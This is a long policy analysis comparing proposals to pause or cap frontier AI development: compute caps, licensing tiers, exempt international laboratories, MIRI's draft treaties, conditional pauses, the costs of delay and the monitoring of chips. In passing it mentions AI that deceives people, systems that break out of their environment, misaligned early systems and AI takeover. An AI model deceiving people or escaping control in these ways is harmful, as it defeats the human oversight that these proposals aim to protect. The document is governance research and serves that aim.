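| Assumption | k | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.8 | 12 months |
| Ten times the compute makes progress only 2.5 times faster | 1.8 | 5 months |
| The company spent 40 per cent on capabilities before the cap | 2.0 | 6.5 months |
| The true share under the cap is 21 per cent, not 15 | 2.2 | 8 months |

The last row shows how large the effect of a 6 per cent auditing error could be if the 6 per cent is a share of all the company's compute and every mistake favours the company.

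The effect of compute on research is the most important assumption and the hardest to test. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a shortage of compute as the best objection to the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself through software alone. If the objection is right, a cap on research compute would be very effective, but there would also be less rapid self-improvement to delay. If AI labour can largely replace experiments, rapid self-improvement is more likely and the cap would do less to delay it.

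*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers some indirect support. In its model, slower growth in compute slows the growth of the time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Within two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the horizon rose steadily with training compute. But that comparison tests how much compute helps a given training method, not how many experiments researchers need to find a better one.

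The simple formula also leaves out growth in the number of chips. This growth shortens the delay because the cap limits research to a share of compute rather than a fixed amount. If a company's compute quadruples every year, 15 per cent of it will exceed the original 66 per cent after about 13 months. The company's research would still be slower than without the cap, but it would have more compute than when the cap began. When the rule ended, the company could quickly move many of its chips from customers back to research, so this design has an overhang too.

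The starting date also matters because the cap cannot slow progress that companies have already made. T therefore shrinks with each month of waiting. Dean and Larsen published the proposal only six weeks before the cap was meant to begin.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommended a similar design in June 2026, with layered restrictions that start with a hard cap on a company's total research compute. It rejects taxes on AI use, bans on new data centres and six-month training pauses as sole measures because of their side effects. Dean and Larsen do not expect their own cap to be enough. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use that time to agree on something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

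## Tiers, licences and a single exempt laboratory

Many proposals treat training runs differently according to their size, and some also according to who carries them out. A single threshold is awkward because a government needs a low one to learn about large projects early, but a ban at that level would stop much harmless work. With several thresholds, the rules can be light for small runs and much stricter for large ones, and inspectors already know a company by the time it approaches the ban. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals with one, two and three thresholds. Above a certain threshold, some proposals ban training for everyone and others reserve it for an international laboratory.

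### A training run on the steps

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) uses the same two thresholds as Miotti's treaty. Between the thresholds, developers must convince a regulator that the risk of human extinction is acceptably low before they train a model. Above the upper threshold, only the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) may train models. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), published the same month, sets out the plan for this body.

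Suppose a company wants to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the estimate for GPT-4. It has 5,000 H100s and runs them at 40 per cent of their peak speed, so the run takes about 174 days. The table shows when the run would pass the limits in several drafts. The figures for *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's 2024 plan, come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals.

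| Compute so far | Time since the start | Rule for runs above this figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 8 minutes | Miotti's treaty requires safeguards and audits |
| 10^22 | 83 minutes | MIRI's draft requires advance approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 | 14 hours | TAISC allows only its joint laboratory to continue |
| 10^24 | 6 days | The MAGIC paper allows only MAGIC to continue, and MIRI's draft forbids the run |
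| 10^25 | 58 days | *A Narrow Path* requires a licence |
| 2.5 × 10^25 | 145 days | TAISC forbids the run to everyone |

The company can calculate the run's total compute in advance, so in practice it would have to settle all this before starting. The run stays far below the 10^27 FLOP at which the ban in *A Narrow Path* applies, a total this cluster would need almost 16 years to reach.

The middle zone would be hard to run. Miotti wants companies to show, for example, that their model cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or that getting round its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. He bases this on nuclear safety, where operators have to keep the estimated risk below a fixed number, but he concedes that experts do not know how to show that an AI system is safe in this way. A regulator who took the requirement literally would approve hardly anything, so the danger threshold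 would in effect become the ban. Ordinary tests might reasonably be enough for a model trained with 10^21 FLOP, but that would be harder to defend just below 10^24 FLOP, which Miotti describes as around the size of ChatGPT.

### A laboratory with its own ceiling

Under Bilge's TAISC, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory may develop models above 10^23 FLOP. The laboratory would also do research on safety and alignment. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the treaty prohibits everyone, including the laboratory, from going above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

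The lower figure is about a third of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and the upper one is just above the estimate for GPT-4. In 2023, the treaty would have kept companies below the training compute of a three-year-old model, while the laboratory could have trained models at about the scale of the best one in existence.

The laboratory's ceiling is 250 times as high as everyone else's. If nobody lowered the limits and algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, companies would need about five years to match what the laboratory could do at the start, or about three years if efficiency rose sixfold every year. The laboratory would have roughly that long to learn how to control such models before companies could build them.

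If governments lowered both of TAISC's limits as fast as efficiency rose, in line with Bilge's open letter, companies would never catch up in this way. But the laboratory would also stay at about GPT-4's level, so it could not study anything much more capable.

### MAGIC

Hausenloy and colleagues propose no fixed compute ceiling for MAGIC. Member states would require cloud companies to block any training run above a set size, with 10^24 FLOP as the suggested limit, and would control exports of AI chips and the equipment for making them. In a footnote, Hausenloy and colleagues recommend using Dalrymple's pair of thresholds to sort the runs. They expect capable models to become smaller and cheaper, so they say MAGIC should lower the limit over time.

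In *Taking control*, MAGIC sets the initial limit and decides how to change it. This avoids the risk of deadlock at the yearly conference in Miotti's treaty. But MAGIC is also the only organisation exempt from the limit, so each time it lowers the limit, it enlarges its own monopoly. Member governments would want some way to overrule it.

A procedure would restrain MAGIC's research. Its researchers would start with models of about GPT-4's size and try to build provably safe ones that are no more capable than existing models. They would move on to more capable models, slowly, only if they succeeded. If they could not prove a model safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The paper acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence for safer designs so far. It also acknowledges that such designs may be slow to develop and could not compete with ordinary ones on an open market, which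 is one reason it proposes a monopoly.

The laboratory would be among the most secure sites in the world, with its computers cut off from the internet. Staff would undergo background checks, know only their own part of the work and face prison for leaking secrets. They could not work on similar projects after leaving. The proposal suggests a neutral location such as Singapore. It cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. But Soviet spies inside that project passed on the design of the plutonium bomb.

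A leak from MAGIC could also undermine the compute limit. One of its research aims is to get the same ability out of smaller models, which might be easier to understand. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that applying such methods to the largest models could make them much more capable. The methods would also help developers who stay below the limit, so a laboratory meant to make the limit safe could speed up the algorithmic progress that erodes it. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states. This vetting protects the limit, but it would also slow the spread of any safety methods the laboratory discovers.

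Miotti also proposes that MAGIC run an emergency system. Officials would watch for signs of danger, alert the consortium and governments, and halt a training run or withdraw a model from use. They would practise every few months, for instance by arranging with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

He imagines the arrangement starting as one country's law. The United States or Britain would first impose a national cap and build its own emergency system. It would then present a treaty at a summit six months after the British AI summit of November 2023, and most of the major AI powers would sign within another six months. No country had adopted such a cap by then.

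### Levels of risk and certified states

Duncan Cass-Beggs and others proposed a *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* in 2024, with steps based on risk rather than compute. According to a summary by Scholefield and colleagues, an international joint laboratory would develop models whose risk exceeds a "tolerable" level. Nobody could develop models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate controls were available.

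Such levels do not have to fall as algorithms improve, because a dangerous model counts as dangerous however little compute it took to train. The regulator avoids the dispute over how fast algorithms are improving, but it has to judge how dangerous a model is, preferably before anyone trains it.

Tests of finished models are only partly helpful. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in a test's wording can alter the result considerably, and that nobody can foresee every way a model might do harm. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology, for example, may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. If Righetti is right, tests are better for clearing models than for showing which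 of them belong in the joint laboratory. The convention would probably still need a compute figure to decide which projects to examine first.

Robert Trager and others (2023) would leave AI development to individual countries. An international body would certify countries, but would not inspect or license companies itself. Certified countries could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries and stop selling those countries specialised chips. This would give countries a commercial reason to regulate their developers, without the need for a joint laboratory as a reward for joining. But certification would not help end a race between two certified countries unless the standards limited what developers may build.

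### The licences in *A Narrow Path*

*A Narrow Path*, by Miotti, Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, combined licences with limits on what AI may do. The plan has three phases. In Phase 0 (Safety), countries pass laws meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 (Stability) adds international institutions so that rivalry between states does not destroy the restrictions. In Phase 2 (Flourishing), scientists develop ways to measure intelligence and to engineer powerful AI that stays under human control.

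Koopmanschap and Barten list these limits from an edition of April 2025:

| | Licence required | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | from 10^25 FLOP | from 10^27 FLOP |
| Computing speed | from 10^17 FLOP per second | from 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Changes to an existing model | if they increase its capabilities | no separate figure |

A separate application licence covers changes that make an existing model more capable, regardless of how much compute they use. This includes fine-tuning that adds little to a FLOP count, though someone has to predict or measure the gain in capability.

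The speed limits are much stricter than the training limits. A cluster of about 100 H100s at peak speed would need a licence, and one of about 10,000 would reach the ban. A cluster running at the maximum permitted speed would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and could do at most about 1.6 × 10^26 in six months. Unless developers link several clusters, they will reach the speed limit long before the training limit. Aguirre's proposal has the same training cap but allows ten times the speed.

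In 2023, Miotti recommended a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, which he co-wrote a year later, sets its ban a thousand times higher, at 10^27. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year and the cap were lowered to match, it would take more than six years to reach his original figure. The compute cap is therefore only a backstop, and the plan depends more on its licences and its bans on particular kinds of AI.

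Those bans cover AI systems that improve other AI systems and systems able to break out of the environment they run in. Developers must also be able to predict and bound what a model can do. A separate policy brief by ControlAI proposes that national regulators license developers above certain compute thresholds and "general intelligence benchmarks", so a model could need a licence because of its abilities as well as its size. Under the plan, these regulators would be independent of politicians, which critics consider unrealistic in China.

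The ban on AI that improves AI drew the most criticism when the authors presented the plan on LessWrong. One commenter thought the rule would be too unpopular to pass, or too weak to matter if softened. The authors replied that it leaves most software alone because it applies only to "found systems", which developers obtain by mathematical optimisation instead of writing the code by hand. The commenter pointed out that this definition seems to include ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. It does, because gradient-based training is a form of optimisation. The definition exempts ordinary programming but little of the AI industry's work, since by 2026 the industry was using such systems to write most of its code.

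Another commenter thought algorithms were the plan's weakness, because governments that watch large data centres still can't easily stop researchers from improving algorithms. A high starting limit makes this objection more serious. If better methods let a company build superintelligence with 10^25 FLOP, it might need a licence, but the compute ban would not stop it.

### Whether anyone should be exempt

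Phase 1 of *A Narrow Path* includes a joint laboratory called GUARD. One LessWrong commenter suggested that it could sell shares and subscriptions like a company, which might make the plan more attractive to the industry. But the laboratory would then have investors who want new products soon, and a main purpose of a joint project is to avoid that pressure.

Critics of exemptions object to the laboratory itself. A compute cap rests on the belief that nobody knows how to control a sufficiently powerful AI, and if so, that is equally true inside an international laboratory, however secure. Critics add that the exemption makes no sense at any limit. If the limit is low enough to exceed safely, governments will be tempted to exceed it for their own projects, and if it is set where the danger begins, exceeding it is dangerous for MAGIC too. They also think the public would accept a ban without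 exceptions more readily than a promise that a more responsible group will do the dangerous work.

Drafters don't know even roughly where the danger begins, although the argument about limits depends on their knowing it. A wide range of runs lies between the clearly safe and the clearly reckless, and careful researchers might learn something from them. In that range, a laboratory that tests its models as it goes and is free to stop is probably less dangerous than several companies racing each other. TAISC fits this reasoning better than MAGIC does, since it confines the laboratory to a band of compute. With MAGIC, the outcome depends on whether the staff and governments would stop if they could not prove a model safe, even after spending years and a great deal of money on it.

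Supporters expect a monopoly to remove most of the reason for haste, because a developer without competitors loses nothing by spending an extra year on safety. MAGIC would also compensate states for giving up their own projects. Hausenloy and colleagues expect its first products to be scientific discoveries, perhaps in medicine, which it could share with every member at almost no extra cost. If it later built safe general-purpose systems, the members would share the profits. Countries without an AI industry would gain a say in a technology they could not otherwise influence. Miotti would also impose sanctions on states that stay out, including export controls on advanced chips.

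These rewards are least attractive to the countries that matter most. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute. It would have to give up that lead for an equal share of the benefits, and would presumably do so only if it feared the race more than it valued winning.

Smaller powers might not be content with MAGIC either. The *Blueprint*, co-written by a former chief scientific adviser to the Indian government, proposes that a group of "bridge powers" build frontier models together, and calls this essential to their sovereignty, competitiveness and national security. A government with those aims might prefer a laboratory it controls to one vote in somebody else's. The plan for MAGIC adds to the problem by concluding, for security reasons, that many states should join the moratorium but few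 should take part in the most advanced research. A state excluded from that research would be asked to trust the others with the most powerful technology in the world.

Hausenloy and colleagues would consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. That could satisfy more governments and allow more varied research. But secrets could leak from more places, and if the coordination failed, the members would already have the equipment for a race.

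Miotti's treaty text omits the exemption and forbids anyone to train above the limit. MAGIC is supposed to produce evidence that people can build more powerful systems safely, but the treaty requires that evidence before anyone starts building them. Researchers would have to get it from smaller models and from theory. If they can, the treaty avoids a dangerous experiment. But Belrose's objection to a pause suggests that researchers can develop control methods only on the powerful systems themselves, in which case the moratorium has no obvious way to end without an exemption.

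A version of MIRI's draft treaty exempts activities rather than an institution. Its Article IV lets an executive council approve exceptions by a two-thirds vote for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, if the agency's director-general considers them safe. Approved runs may exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. Developers would have a strong incentive to describe a general-purpose model as a medical one, so inspectors would have to check its capabilities as well as its stated purpose. The exception gives states less reason to join than a share in MAGIC would, but it lets them keep useful specialised systems without anyone having to build a general one.

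## Pauses that last until conditions are met

A ban needs a rule for when it ends as well as rules for who is exempt. A conditional pause either stops larger training runs until somebody shows that they are safe, or allows them until somebody shows that they are dangerous. How the pause works in practice depends largely on what must be shown and to whom.

### PauseAI and the GPT-4 limit

PauseAI wants a ban on training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Under its October 2024 proposal, a model counts as more powerful if it has over 10^12 parameters, took over 10^25 FLOP to train, or is likely to surpass GPT-4's abilities. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would stay legal. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would have to approve smaller training runs, perhaps those of a billion parameters or more. Every deployment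 would also need its approval, after tests for dangerous capabilities.

Any country could start the pause alone, and PauseAI urges the United States, or just California, to do so immediately. It does not expect a country to stay paused for long while others continue, so it also wants a treaty that every UN member signs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that a partial pause would gain little time. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

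PauseAI's ban would end only when developers can guarantee safety and the resulting systems are under strong democratic control. PauseAI accepts that the alignment problem may have no solution, in which case the ban would be permanent. The condition about democratic control may be just as hard to meet. Many of the governments that would have to sign the treaty are not democratic, and PauseAI does not say who would judge whether the control was strong enough.

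The limit is outdated. In the spring of 2023, when GPT-4 was the best model available, a ban on anything stronger would have frozen the frontier. By 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its agreement, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, starting with GPT-4. PauseAI has no rule for such models once they are in use, so a company could presumably keep selling a model far better than GPT-4 even though it could not train a new one only slightly better than GPT-4.

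The three criteria also no longer cover the same models. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year since GPT-4's release in March 2023, a run of 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 achieves what would have taken about 6 × 10^26 FLOP with 2023 methods, or about 30 times the estimate for GPT-4. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, with about 5 × 10^24 FLOP and roughly 120 billion parameters, falls below both numerical limits. Only the criterion of expected abilities would have stopped it, and PauseAI admits that this criterion is hard to apply.

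Governments could update the limit by replacing GPT-4 with the best model that exists when the pause begins. But companies would then hurry to finish their largest runs before that date, and every month of negotiation would raise the permitted level. Keeping GPT-4 as the reference avoids this but would require the industry to give up more each year.

### A pause that starts with an audit

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would let developers keep training models above a compute threshold as long as they submit to audits. Government AI safety institutes would test each model at intervals during training, with access to its internal workings. They would look for signs that people could lose control of the model, that it could malfunction in other ways or that criminals could misuse it. If they found the risk unacceptable, the country concerned would have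 to make the developer pause. The treaty would ideally cover military projects too, and no international laboratory would be exempt.

The institutes could also demand a safety case, a documented argument that the risk stays below a stated level. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, set a goal of keeping each new reactor's chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's information security and risk management.

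Scholefield and colleagues give no figure for the threshold. The institutes would set it, revise it and decide how to count compute. This avoids the problem that PauseAI's limit ran into, but a government signing the treaty would not know how many of its companies' models would be subject to audit.

The treaty is also unclear about who bears the burden of proof. It requires the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. Yet it calls for a pause only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on them. For most advanced models, the tests would not establish either. If doubt is enough to stop a run, the treaty comes close to a standing ban above the threshold, but if the institutes need proof of danger, most runs would go ahead.

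For the second case, Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's advice to identify the evidence that would persuade politicians and then design tests to produce it. His example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. A clear result would be hard to dismiss. Such a trial is harder to imagine for loss of control, since a convincing demonstration might require a system that is already dangerous.

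A pause under this treaty applies to one model at a time, so it is easier to order than a general halt, and the developer can get it lifted by fixing the fault and asking for another audit. But if the danger came from a training method that every company used, the institutes would have to stop each run separately, while other companies kept training until their own audits.

Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty must include the United States and China to be effective. They list the United States, but not China, among the places with a safety institute or something similar. They also expect that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own jurisdiction, so countries would have to accept each other's results. In effect, an American and a Chinese institute would each clear their own country's models and would be under pressure to be lenient.

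### Two drafts from MIRI

MIRI's leaders have endorsed a much stricter approach. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and its website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Two months later, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published its own proposed agreement, which reuses much of the draft treaty's text.

Both texts require approval for training runs of 10^22 FLOP or more and ban new runs above 10^24. Both define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They presume that anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation is trying to build it, so inspectors don't have to prove intent.

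The main differences concern who decides.

| | Book's treaty, September 2025 | MIRI's agreement, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive council | 15 countries: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones | The United States and China at first |
| Ordinary decisions | Simple majority | Unanimous |
| Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | May go ahead if the agency has not responded or asked for more time within 30 days | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
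| Exceptions to the ban | Two-thirds of the council must agree | The technical body grants them, and either country can veto |
| Emergency change to a limit | Lapses after 30 days unless a majority approves it | Lapses after 30 days unless both countries approve it |
| Amendments | Every party must accept | Both countries must agree |

The September version resembles an ordinary United Nations treaty, except that the permanent members have no veto. Ten countries make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to change a global compute limit, even if the United States and China objected. Neither country is likely to sign such a treaty. The November version gives both a veto, which makes the agreement easier to join but harder to adapt.

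Both texts also contain a smaller pause like the one Scholefield and colleagues propose. If a monitored run below the cap unexpectedly shows worrying abilities, the agency may halt it, or a whole class of similar runs, until it considers them safe. This supplements the standing ban on runs above the cap, which covers systems that nobody can yet evaluate.

The advice on how to begin also changed. In the notes to its treaty, If Anyone Builds It acknowledges that governments might prefer to take smaller steps first but recommends against it, arguing that the situation is already out of hand. MIRI later described a gradual route in which the United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between officials, tell each other about major training runs, and test ways to verify limits before agreeing on any. Arms control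 has usually developed this way, but these stages could take years, and the agreement's limits were chosen for the algorithms of about 2025.

### Who can declare the danger over

MIRI's agreement is meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. The commentary suggests some signs that this point has come:

- researchers have successfully solved alignment problems for years
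- experts agree that the methods would work on a superintelligence
- strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems
- a globally monitored project exists that would proceed with due caution

Governments could add conditions about unemployment, the concentration of power or international stability. None of this is binding, and the details remain open.

Scholefield and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has said evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. A test can show that a model fails at a particular dangerous task when tested, but it gives much less evidence of how a far more capable successor would behave. MIRI thinks the hardest alignment problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake. If so, a good record with weaker systems would be encouraging but inconclusive, and researchers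 could get a record with stronger systems only by building them.

That leaves expert agreement as the main evidence, but experts disagree widely. In a 2023 survey that MIRI cites, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that surpasses people at every task. A government could easily find experts to support either keeping the ban or ending it.

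MIRI asks governments to prepare for a halt that could last decades. It thinks five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also not be enough. It gives two reasons not to count on AI to speed up alignment research. The first systems able to help may not be good enough to solve the problem, while more capable ones would be more dangerous. The early systems might also be misaligned, in which case people could neither trust their work nor safely get useful work out of them.

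The ban would also be hard to end legally. The book's treaty has no end date, and allowing superintelligence would require amending its first article, which any party could block. A single country could leave much more easily, by giving 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. To offset this, the treaty requires a departing country to first hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, but a great power that had decided to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to comply.

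Under the November text, either the United States or China could keep the ban in force by refusing to amend it. Whichever country was behind in AI would have a reason to refuse even if it thought the danger had passed, since a ban keeps the leader from using its advantage.

### The price of waiting

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, supports restraint and thinks a wise civilisation would delay superintelligence by several years. But he objects to demanding formal proof or near-total consensus before development resumes, because he thinks waiting has downsides that advocates of restraint sometimes overlook.

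People die while the world waits, and civilisation stays exposed to other catastrophes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If safe superintelligence would greatly reduce those dangers, each year of delay carries a risk of its own. The trade-off fits in one line. Let r be the chance of catastrophe if developers build superintelligence now, and h the yearly background risk that a safe superintelligence would remove. Another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as

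yearly fall in r > h × (1 − r)

The left side is the safety gained. The right side is the chance that some other disaster strikes first, multiplied by the chance that building now would have gone well.

Carlsmith uses two values for h. For an individual, he uses a yearly risk of about 0.75 per cent, because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. For civilisation as a whole, he assumes 0.1 per cent a year, or roughly 10 per cent over a century. He concludes that a delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks this is easy to achieve for years, though perhaps not for decades.

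The table applies the formula to an invented case in which the risk starts at 30 per cent and halves at regular intervals as research advances.

| Time for the risk to halve | Best wait for people now alive (h = 0.75%) | Risk when the wait ends | Best wait for civilisation (h = 0.1%) | Risk when the wait ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8 years | 2% | 13 years | 0.3% |
| 5 years | 13 years | 5% | 27 years | 0.7% |
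| 20 years | 15 years | 18% | 68 years | 3% |
| 50 years | None | 30% | 108 years | 7% |

The best time to end a pause always comes while some risk remains, so a rule that requires guaranteed safety would make the pause too long. But the table also includes waits of several decades, as MIRI wants, if the interests of future generations count heavily and research is slow. The dispute over years or decades is therefore partly about whose interests matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who analysed the question in 2026 from the standpoint of people now alive, generally favours a slowdown of a few years at most. Carlsmith considers leaving out future people a glaring moral omission.

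In this model, if the risk never fell, waiting would never be worthwhile, and the best choice under its formula would be to build superintelligence at once, with a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe. PauseAI draws the opposite conclusion, that nobody should ever build it. The model's answer depends on the assumptions that only superintelligence can remove the background risk and that civilisation's main aim is to reach a future with superintelligence in it. Carlsmith warns that the second assumption is a value judgment. Someone who thinks people could live well without superintelligence, and reduce the risk of war and pandemics by other means, has no reason to accept that risk of catastrophe.

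The background risk may also change during the pause. It would rise if existing AI helped more people to make biological weapons, and fall if narrower AI tools improved medicine and defence. If it rose, each additional year of the pause would carry more risk than the last. Carlsmith gives this as an argument for pausing earlier, before the ability to make such weapons spreads.

He would prefer continued restraint at each new level of capability, with standards that developers can realistically meet before moving to the next. Regulators could adjust the standards in response to developments such as secret projects catching up. This is closer to the audits of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty than to a single long halt.

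Under a conditional pause, unlike a plain ban, an American company might also have to reveal how its next model works to show foreign inspectors that it is safe. The US government would assume that China learned those secrets immediately and could use them in a hidden project. Scholefield and colleagues largely avoid this by letting national institutes test their own country's models, but then each country has to trust its rival's verdict. MIRI's proposal would let American and Chinese inspectors see the code and data of monitored runs, which is easier to accept because those runs are small and use only approved methods. Inspectors approving a more capable successor would see much more valuable secrets.

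### How long a halt can last

The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to a complete halt, which it calls "Plan S", but recommends Plan A instead, mainly because even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so. It notes that the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, fell apart after about thirty years. If a halt collapsed, the race would resume, perhaps in the middle of an international crisis. The group would rather use the years when countries are still cooperating to develop AI slowly. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's writers, as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

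The other reason is that a longer halt gives secret projects more time to catch up. Carlsmith illustrates this with an estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. If the leading developer stops, a rogue project with a tenth of its compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. If the compute needed fell sixfold each year, these times would shrink to about 15 and 31 months.

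That assumes algorithms keep improving at the old rate. Carlsmith expects them to improve more slowly during a pause. He thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing a disaster for at least a few years and possibly quite a bit longer, but that secret research could cause a halt of several decades to fail. He also argues that the first years of delay are the most valuable for safety research. If so, even a halt that eventually fails could be worthwhile.

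The prospect of collapse is an argument against Plan A as well as against a halt. Forethought argues that Plan A would fail more dangerously, because the world would have built many more chips by then. A halt under MIRI's agreement would have a milder form of this problem. The agreement lets companies keep their chips and make new ones under supervision, so a country that broke it could start training soon afterwards. MIRI admits that destroying the chips and the factories would give other countries far more time to react, perhaps a decade or more. It chose the more permissive version so that people could keep using existing AI.

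Soares responded to Plan A when it came out in July 2026, in comments that appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. He called it the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but doubted that it would work as written. He expects that people working on alignment together with AI systems will probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer is likely that they should stop pursuing superintelligence with modern methods, and that they are unlikely to listen. At most, he hopes Plan A would produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a full halt.

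This answers only half of the objection. The AI Futures Project itself says that a halt is better if the treaty would hold and more capable AI would not help much with safety. Soares disputes that more capable AI would help, but he does not show that the treaty would hold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* had already conceded that lasting as long as necessary "may not be practical". It says leaders might one day have to choose between letting a secret project win and abandoning the agreement so they can build superintelligence themselves. MIRI argues that a halt might fail but that a race would probably end in extinction.

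A halt could be more stable than an ordinary arms agreement. In an ordinary arms race, each side gains by building more weapons whatever the other does. Carlsmith argues that superintelligence may be different, because a country that builds it can destroy itself too. In his hypothetical case of two rivals, if one rushes ahead and builds it first, the chance of extinction is 50 or 60 per cent, depending on which one does. If both go slowly, the chance is 10 per cent, and the resulting world order is a compromise between them.

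Suppose a government values a world under its own leadership at 1, extinction at 0 and a world under its rival's leadership at v, and values the compromise halfway between the two. If its rival is going slowly, the government can expect

- from rushing: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- from going slowly: 0.9 × (1 + v)/2 = 0.45 + 0.45v

Going slowly is better whenever v is above about 0.11, so a government would have reason to break the halt only if it regarded its rival's leadership as nearly as bad as extinction. If the rival rushes, however, rushing is better for the government too, so both the halt and the race can be stable.

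The result depends heavily on what each government believes. A new leader who put the risk of rushing at 10 per cent instead of 50 would expect 0.9 from rushing, which is more than going slowly could yield for any v below 1. The halt would therefore have to survive every change of leadership in both countries. Its success could make that harder, because if nobody builds a dangerous system for twenty years, voters and politicians may come to doubt that the danger was real.

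Other critics fear that a pause would last too long. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that there is a considerable chance that a society intending only to pause AI would in practice ban it indefinitely. It compares this with existing bans, including one concerning human genomes, that governments may never lift unless they can no longer enforce them. MIRI's exit rules make this outcome more likely because a single objection can keep the ban in place.

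Governments could instead agree to a halt that expires after a set number of years unless they renew it. Carlsmith mentions such sunset clauses as a way to stop the institutions that run a halt from becoming entrenched. The clauses would keep a halt from becoming permanent by accident, but would also give everyone an end date to prepare for.

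## How compliance would be checked and enforced

A country that stops its own large training runs will want proof that its rivals have stopped too. Of all the drafts, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* explains most fully how to get that proof. Countries would declare their AI chips, gather them in monitored sites, let inspectors check what the chips compute, and act against anyone who trains above 10^24 FLOP. The draft leaves much to unwritten annexes, including the precise definition of an AI chip.

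Miotti's treaty covers monitoring in four short paragraphs. Governments report the amount and location of "large concentrations" of advanced chips, but the treaty does not define a minimum size. They also promise to negotiate a protocol for independent investigators. In 2023, Miotti thought a government could monitor a national cap because only a few major data centres were powerful enough for advanced AI. That may have been true for the largest models, but a 10^24 FLOP training run needs far fewer chips.

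### Declaring and gathering the chips

Under MIRI's agreement, each country has 120 days to register every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, and must update the register at least every 90 days. The register lists each cluster's location, the number and type of its chips, and how they are connected. Owners must give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction, so nobody can report working chips as broken and keep using them.

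Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned once they had cameras and inspectors. Owners of clusters below about 1,000 H100s would have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

New chips are easier to track than old ones. Scher (2025) guesses in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories make all the main processors for AI chips. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a registered site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could sell each other chips fairly freely, but sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a factory can keep making chips for many years.

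To find existing chips, governments could compare sales records with declarations, look for unusual power use and interview the people who build and maintain data centres. MIRI estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If inspectors missed 1 per cent of the lower figure, those 1,000 chips could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in 12 days.

### How long a hidden cluster needs

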